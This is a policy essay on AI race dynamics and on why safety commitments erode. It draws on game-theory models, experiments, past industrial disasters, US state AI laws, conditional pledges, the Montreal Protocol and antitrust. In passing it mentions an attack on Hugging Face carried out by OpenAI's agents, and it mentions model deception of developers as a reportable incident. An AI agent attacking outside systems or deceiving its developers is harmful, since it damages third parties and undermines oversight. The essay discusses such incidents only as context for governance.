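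Researchers who study rival countries have similar disagreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If the states fear losing control of AI enough, both pause. If they fear it much less than losing the race, both race, most likely when they are evenly matched. If their fears fall between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but worry about being the only one to stop, as in the example where racing alone has a payoff of 2. Another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake.

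By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when extinction is possible. It assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who arrives later, as in the example where racing alone yields 4. Nobody has measured the prize or the danger well enough to settle the matter. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but even they think the room for a joint pause currently looks limited.

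Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, and companies presumably do too. A frightening test result could therefore influence rivals in a way that a pledge, which only states one company's intentions, can't. Rivals who see the result may conclude that winning the race is worth less than they thought.

### Pledges that carry a penalty

A penalty for breaking promises can make voluntary commitments work without relying much on trust. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Ignoring safety saves money and speeds up work, but a winner who does so may lose everything in a disaster.

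If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, carelessness spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers as a group would be better off if everyone were careful. Below 33%, carelessness is better for the group too, so punishing all of it would do harm.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree in advance to be safe. If a developer breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers who refuse to agree can take risks without punishment. Across the short races they studied, these agreements produced much more safety where the group needed it and still allowed useful risk-taking elsewhere.

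In the main simulations, developers who offer to be safe will race if the offer is refused, much as a rival clause would allow. The penalty gives the agreement its force, and most of the AI industry's safety promises have no penalty. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer. If it could kill everyone, letting a competitor refuse the agreement and race freely would be much more dangerous.

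### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced for money. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

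Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that higher risk would make people more careful and that cautious people would choose safety more often. The data supported neither prediction. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%.

The clearest other pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players who started with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them. Those who fell behind seemed to take more risks, but the estimated effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, so another experiment should test them.

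Players were also more likely to switch to safety after their opponent had been safe, which is modest evidence against the idea that only bad behaviour spreads. However, each race had only two players, so a careful player needed only one other person to respond. With five companies, one that still races could undo the good example of the others.

### Why cooperation wears away

The best-known evidence that cooperation decays comes from public-goods experiments, in which people can keep money or put it into a shared project. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), Fischbacher and Gächter gave 140 students in Zurich this choice in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group.

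If all four players contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute gets 44, so keeping the tokens always earns more, just as racing does when the payoff for racing alone is 4.

The students played ten rounds in groups that the researchers reshuffled each time. They gave generously at first, but contributions fell in all six sessions. Selfish students may have caused the decline by leading others to give less. In a separate task, 23% of the students contributed nothing regardless of what others gave, while 55% gave more when others gave more.

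Fischbacher and Gächter found that cooperation would decline even without the selfish students. Most of those who responded to other people's generosity gave a little less than they expected from the others. When everyone does this, the average falls, people lower their expectations and then give less again. In a hypothetical group with no selfish members, where each person gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 3.9 by the tenth round.

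An AI company that aims to be nearly as careful as its competitors could take part in the same kind of decline. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than any competitor it cites would limit that decline.

However, the students were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other or punish anyone, whereas AI companies face the same few rivals repeatedly. The experiment therefore shows how good intentions can erode when nothing supports them, but not how quickly they would erode in an industry with named companies and outside evaluators.

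### When nothing goes wrong

A company can also drift away from its own standards without looking at its rivals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

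Vaughan developed the concept of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each shuttle came back safely, so managers accepted the damage. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and the burden of proof gradually reversed, so that by the night before the disaster engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe, where once they had to show that it was safe. They warned that the seals might fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

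The managers mistakenly treated the absence of disaster as strong evidence of safety. Suppose skipping part of a test causes a disaster 2% of the time. A company that skips it for 20 releases in a row still has a 67% chance of having no disasters. If the company initially thought the shortcut was equally likely to be harmless or to carry this 2% risk, 20 clean releases should raise its confidence that the shortcut is harmless only from 50% to 60%.

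Barkett and colleagues identify three other causes of drift. The first is pressure to produce. The second is "structural secrecy", in which warnings get lost between departments without anyone deliberately hiding them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators had become used to handling small faults informally, so the people who could have acted on the information never received it. The third is oversight that loses its independence. Before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing employees had carried out much of the model's safety certification on behalf of the American aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers.

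All of these causes can operate in a company that follows its procedures. Barkett and colleagues therefore argue that safety frameworks may protect less than they seem to, since AI developers define and enforce their own. They see the same false assurance when a company takes passed tests and a lack of incidents as proof that both the model and the tests are good.

The comparison is plausible but doesn't prove that AI companies are drifting. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works rather than how often it ends in failure. A company that drifted for years and then corrected itself would probably never have attracted an official inquiry. Some of the loosening at AI companies was also deliberate, unlike a standard that slips without anyone noticing. Anthropic, for example,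 spent about a year rewriting its policy and explained why.

Drift also depends on nothing going visibly wrong. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did little damage, but Amodei treated it as a warning and changed his position. In an industry with frequent small accidents, norms may weaken during quiet months and recover after each scare.

### Do abandoned norms stay dead?

International relations scholars disagree about whether norms ever die. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) concluded that some do, including the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) used six cases to study why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. It found that when no international negotiating system covers a norm, challengers attack it by simply not complying.

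AI safety promises have no such system behind them, because each company can edit its own policy. We therefore expect challengers to break the promises without first asking anyone to change them. xAI did roughly this when it released a model that exceeded the company's limit on lying. Anthropic did something milder when it publicly narrowed its promise before the promise required it to stop.

*Why norms rarely die* replies that compliance rises and falls over time and that states often add exceptions to a norm or reinterpret it without killing it. *How Norms Die*, an article on torture and assassination in American security policy, also allows that a norm can lie dormant and then revive. These are fair warnings against declaring a norm dead too early. But if every decline counts as a fluctuation, no evidence could show that a norm had died.

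Part of the disagreement is about how to measure a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) explains that some researchers look at a norm's legal standing, while others look at compliance or at how far states express agreement about it. The norm that AI companies should slow down when the danger is high was stronger in executives' statements in late 2026 than ever before, but weaker in written policies than in 2023, because Anthropic no longer promised to pause alone. It had probably grown stronger in practice, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all announced that they had slowed or delayed something.

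Research trends can also affect how fragile norms seem. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) write that scholars in the 1990s mostly studied how norms emerge and spread, and later turned to norms that seemed to be eroding. Neither group of cases is a fair sample of all norms.

### Reasons to doubt a general asymmetry

Some safety practices have formed quickly. Within about two months of Amodei's essay, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with resident evaluators, which was faster than any leading company dismantled its safety framework. But admitting six evaluators demands less of a company than delaying a model, and the difference in speed reflects this more than whether a norm is forming or collapsing.

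Cooperation can also return after it has decayed. Fischbacher and Gächter mention a 1988 experiment in which James Andreoni restarted a public-goods game and contributions recovered. The players already knew the incentives by then, so contributions had not fallen simply because players learned that selfishness earned them more. A new agreement or a new chief executive might give companies a similar chance to start again. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. Some of the behaviour the promise was supposed to produce came back without the written commitment.

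In Acemoglu and Jackson's model of prominent leaders, a habit of not cooperating can also weaken as the last visible bad example recedes into the past. They add that an amnesty, which loosens the link between past conduct and future rewards, can sometimes help cooperation emerge. A company might be more willing to admit that it had skipped a test if admitting it did not mean losing its next contract.

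Habits, staff and contracts probably slow a collapse as well. To end its arrangement with METR, Anthropic would have to revoke the access of six people, who would notice and could tell the public. Safety researchers' careers depend on the work continuing, and engineers who have built a test into their release process may keep running it because removing it is a nuisance. Similarly, most of the large American banks kept their climate targets after leaving the alliance. But contracts can also support racing, because a company that has agreed to rent computers for several years must pay for them whether or not it uses them to train a model.

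### What the dates can show

Only two of the business cases, the banking alliance and the diversity programmes, allow a direct comparison of how fast norms formed and collapsed, and in both the collapse was faster. The speeds were closer in AI. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks within 18 months of the first, and the three leading developers made their main loosening changes over about 16 months.

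The two business comparisons prove little. If formation and collapse were equally likely to be faster, collapse would still be faster in both cases a quarter of the time. Both norms also fell under pressure from the same American government, so the two cases are hardly independent evidence. The result depends, too, on when the measurement starts. Companies had been removing diversity goals from executive pay for three years before most observers would have called it a collapse, and the nine hours in September 2026 followed a summer of incidents, resignations and open letters.

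## What keeps a safety norm in place when opinion shifts

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause alone because the promise existed only in its own policy. The company didn't need any outsider's agreement to change it, and no one outside could fine it for doing so. Some mechanisms would make a commitment harder to abandon, and others would help companies make one together.

### What state laws require

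Executives can withdraw a voluntary promise when they stop believing in it, and so can their successors. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, limits that freedom. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year and have used over 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They still choose their own thresholds, but they can no longer legally ignore them or mislead the public about compliance.

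The law does much less to stop a company from loosening its framework openly. A company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, so these provisions would not have prevented it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, which helped change Amodei's mind, hurt nobody, so a similar attack might not count.

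New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law.

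Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California and New York both considered requiring audits but left the requirement out of their final laws. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit among the duties in an earlier version of RAISE.

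Penalties are modest. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the heaviest duties. A company might pay that to release a valuable model a month early, although it would also have to explain itself in public.

### The federal rules Amodei proposed

None of these laws sets a limit on how fast companies may improve their models. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block releases. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for a federal law:

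1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license examine every frontier model, and the government can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company gives resident evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
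5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The last two principles address each company's fear of being the only one to slow down. If the law binds every company and the government enforces it, none has to guess whether its rivals are sincere. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't achieve this because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

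Officials would still have to decide which models are too dangerous. Lifland supports giving them that power but expects their judgements to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He is more hopeful than Amodei about capping how much computing power companies use for AI research. Such a cap would probably be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can prove that a model is dangerous.

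Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction. The difficulty of passing a law also makes it last. A Congress that lost interest in AI safety would have to pass another law to repeal the first, whereas a chief executive who lost interest could change company policy in an afternoon.

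### Do the big companies write the rules?

Critics object that the largest AI companies are shaping the laws to suit themselves. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic released a legislative proposal that month and pledged substantial money to support it.

Large companies might want rules that keep newcomers out, or rules so mild that they change nothing. The state laws give little support to the first possibility, because their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. The second has more evidence. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 largely required the frameworks that the main developers already published.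 A federal executive order was also weakened before Trump signed it. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release, and the signed version allows 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A consultant quoted there says the change followed objections from industry and from David Sacks, the adviser who later called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

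A mild law can still be useful, because it stops the least careful company from doing even less. It also gives legislators a text to strengthen after the next accident.

### Checking what rivals do

Even a sincere company may abandon a norm because it wrongly suspects its rivals of cheating. Amodei calls resident evaluators the key to verifying any pacing promise, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

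In the example of five companies, a company is better off being careful only if it is about 84% sure that each rival is careful too. Suppose a company is only 80% sure, so it races. Suppose also that evaluators inside each rival never accuse a careful company and catch a careless one a quarter of the time. A clean report then raises the company's confidence in that rival from 80% to just over 84%. If all four rivals get clean reports, the company has reason to be careful.

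The bar for the evaluators is this low only if the companies already nearly trust each other. If a company starts out only 50% sure of each rival, the evaluators must catch about 81% of careless companies to change its choice.

The companies' current agreements with evaluators include redactions, limits on scope and publication delays, which reduce that percentage. An evaluator who may examine finished models but not training schedules would miss a secret speed-up. A report that arrives three months late gives a cheating company a three-month lead. Bank supervisors also have the advantage of working for a government that can order a bank to change, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

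If racing alone pays more than joint restraint, verification helps only because rivals can respond sooner, or because a regulator can impose a penalty.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A conditional pledge addresses the reluctance to go first. Each company signs a promise that takes effect only once a set number of companies have signed, and then binds all of them on the same day. When four companies each say they will slow down if the other three do, they could all wait forever. A single pledge that takes effect at four signatures would let them slow down together.

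Suppose the five companies from the earlier example consider a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. Each company gets 3 points if they all take care and 1 point if they all race.

| What the other four do | This company signs | This company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All four sign | Everyone is careful: 3 | The pledge lapses and everyone races: 1 |
| At least one refuses | The pledge lapses and everyone races: 1 | The pledge lapses and everyone races: 1 |

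Signing is never worse than refusing, no matter how little the company trusts its rivals to sign. This is true even if racing alone would be worth 4 points, because a company that refuses doesn't get to race alone. Once the pledge takes effect, though, a company would gain one point by cheating, so signatories need to face a penalty of more than one point.

It is difficult to choose how many signatures should trigger the pledge. If all five companies must sign, any one of them can block it. Mark Zuckerberg might well do so, since *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that he doesn't want to join a pact. If four signatures are enough, those four companies may be bound while the fifth races, which leaves them with nothing. And if racing alone is worth 4, each company would like to be the one that doesn't sign.

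Conditional pledges and rival clauses both make one company's restraint depend on what others do. A rival clause binds a company from the start, but one careless competitor can release it. Under a conditional pledge, a company is bound only once enough others have signed. If the pledge lapses as soon as one signatory leaves, it works like a rival clause from the day it takes effect.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

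The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The treaty would take effect in 1989 only if at least eleven governments, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members also agreed to ban trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. They could not withdraw until they had carried out their duties for four years, so one early departure could not release the rest.

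DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in the 1970s that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. DuPont decided for itself whether the evidence met that condition, as an AI company does with a capability limit. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the world. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

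The panel's findings best explain why DuPont changed its mind that month, but the treaty meant the decision would cost DuPont much less. Governments had already agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, so DuPont's competitors faced cuts too. DuPont was also developing substitutes, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

Later agreements tightened the treaty until it required a full phase-out of CFCs, and governments could check the results by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

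AI companies would find restraint harder than CFC producers did. CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's business, and it could sell substitutes to the same customers. Frontier models are most of Anthropic's business, and it has no harmless substitute to offer. Foreign scientists can also detect secret CFC production by measuring the atmosphere, but they couldn't detect a secret training run that way.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

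DuPont did not need a pact with its competitors because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A private pledge among AI companies to slow down would be such a pact, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether they had good effects, but they weigh the benefits and harms of other kinds of cooperation under a test called the rule of reason.

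A safety motive may not help much as a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. One of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

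A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, even after seeing a rival do so. A cascade of separate decisions is therefore legally safer than a binding agreement between competitors, though an agreement would probably last longer. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows them all.

Congress has considered changing this. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that at one stage of negotiations in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the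 request "a ruse".

Companies may not need an exemption for much of their joint safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they already have several legal routes, which offer varying protection. Some of the Chamber's experts favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Such a letter could reassure companies that want to share test methods or incident reports, but it would not stop customers from suing, as four chatbot subscribers did in September 2026. To agree on release dates, companies would need either a law that protects them from such suits or one that sets the limits directly.

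### What airlines do not compete on

Airlines offer an example of restraint that does not limit how much anyone sells. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how, by the 1930s, unwritten rules kept reminders of danger out of airline advertisements, including pictures of mountains, night flying and maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security. An aviation security expert quoted by Gioino says the industry stopped advertising itself as "safe" after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988.

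Airlines followed this norm out of self-interest, without a pact, because one airline's talk of crashes can frighten passengers away from every airline. Gioino thinks Amodei makes the mistake this norm prevents when he presents Anthropic as the safe company. Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety because competition gives them a reason to improve.

Airlines could stay silent about safety without much harm because regulators certified their aircraft and independent investigators explained their crashes. If AI companies stopped discussing safety before they had comparable oversight, customers would know less about it and companies would gain less from being careful.

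The way airlines share safety information is a better model for AI. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and other aviation workers. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, so a pilot can admit a mistake without losing a licence. Airlines also pool flight data after removing details that could identify a crew. Sharing these reports and data counters the normalisation of deviance, because people learn about a dangerous shortcut before it causes a crash. AI companies could also pool near misses, but reports of some incidents would reveal a company's research methods or give attackers a new technique.

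### Counting hidden agreement

When people support a norm but think their colleagues don't, a poll can correct the mistake without anyone having to speak up first. An outside body could ask executives or staff the same questions, promise anonymity and publish only totals. In Andreoni's experiment with blue and green, a poll helped most groups to change. Schroeder and Prentice found that students who discussed their shared misperception about drinking reported drinking less months later than a comparison group.

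If a poll covered only the four leaders of the main American labs, publishing just the totals could still reveal how individuals answered. Polling 60 directors, research heads and chief executives from ten companies would protect respondents better. The poll should ask about something specific, such as "Would you support delaying your next model by three months if your closest rivals did the same?" Most leaders had already endorsed pacing in general by late 2026, so a general question would reveal little.

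A poll of executives could backfire. If only 20% said they would support a delay, those who wanted to race would learn that most of their peers agreed with them. Respondents also risk nothing by claiming to support a delay they would later oppose. Repeating the poll every year would at least show whether support had fallen or the subject had just dropped out of the news, but it couldn't preserve a norm that people no longer want.

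### Protecting employees who speak

Employees are often the first to notice that a company has broken a promise, but they may lose their jobs for reporting it. SB 53 reduces this risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees from retaliation when they report violations of it to the authorities. Before SB 53, breaking a safety framework was usually not illegal, so employees who reported it would not have had this protection. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents are also protected when they report catastrophic risks, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform the board every quarter.

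The protection leaves out many people who are likely to notice problems. It covers neither contractors, whom companies often hire for red-teaming, nor the organisations that evaluate models. To count as catastrophic, a risk must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer may sincerely fear an accident without being able to show that it would be that large.

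The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000, which is trivial for such companies, though an employee can also sue for damages. The institute adds that the state office receiving incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Reports made through these channels go to managers and officials rather than to the public. The Anthropic researchers who backed Jacob Coxon on social media were relying mainly on their employer's tolerance.

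### Developers in China

American laws and pledges could slow American companies while Chinese developers carried on. All six corporate signatories of the White House accord are American, and no agreement between the United States and China limits the pace of AI development. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not slow development.

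Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centers remotely. He also wants better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. These measures might give American companies time to be careful without needing China's consent. Lifland doubts that they would give companies enough time, and he favors an early American pause partly because it would show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

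China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, a year after richer members had agreed to a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs. If it had stayed out, it would have lost that money and some trade. Chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer Chinese developers in return for developing AI more slowly, and Amodei wants to keep withholding them.
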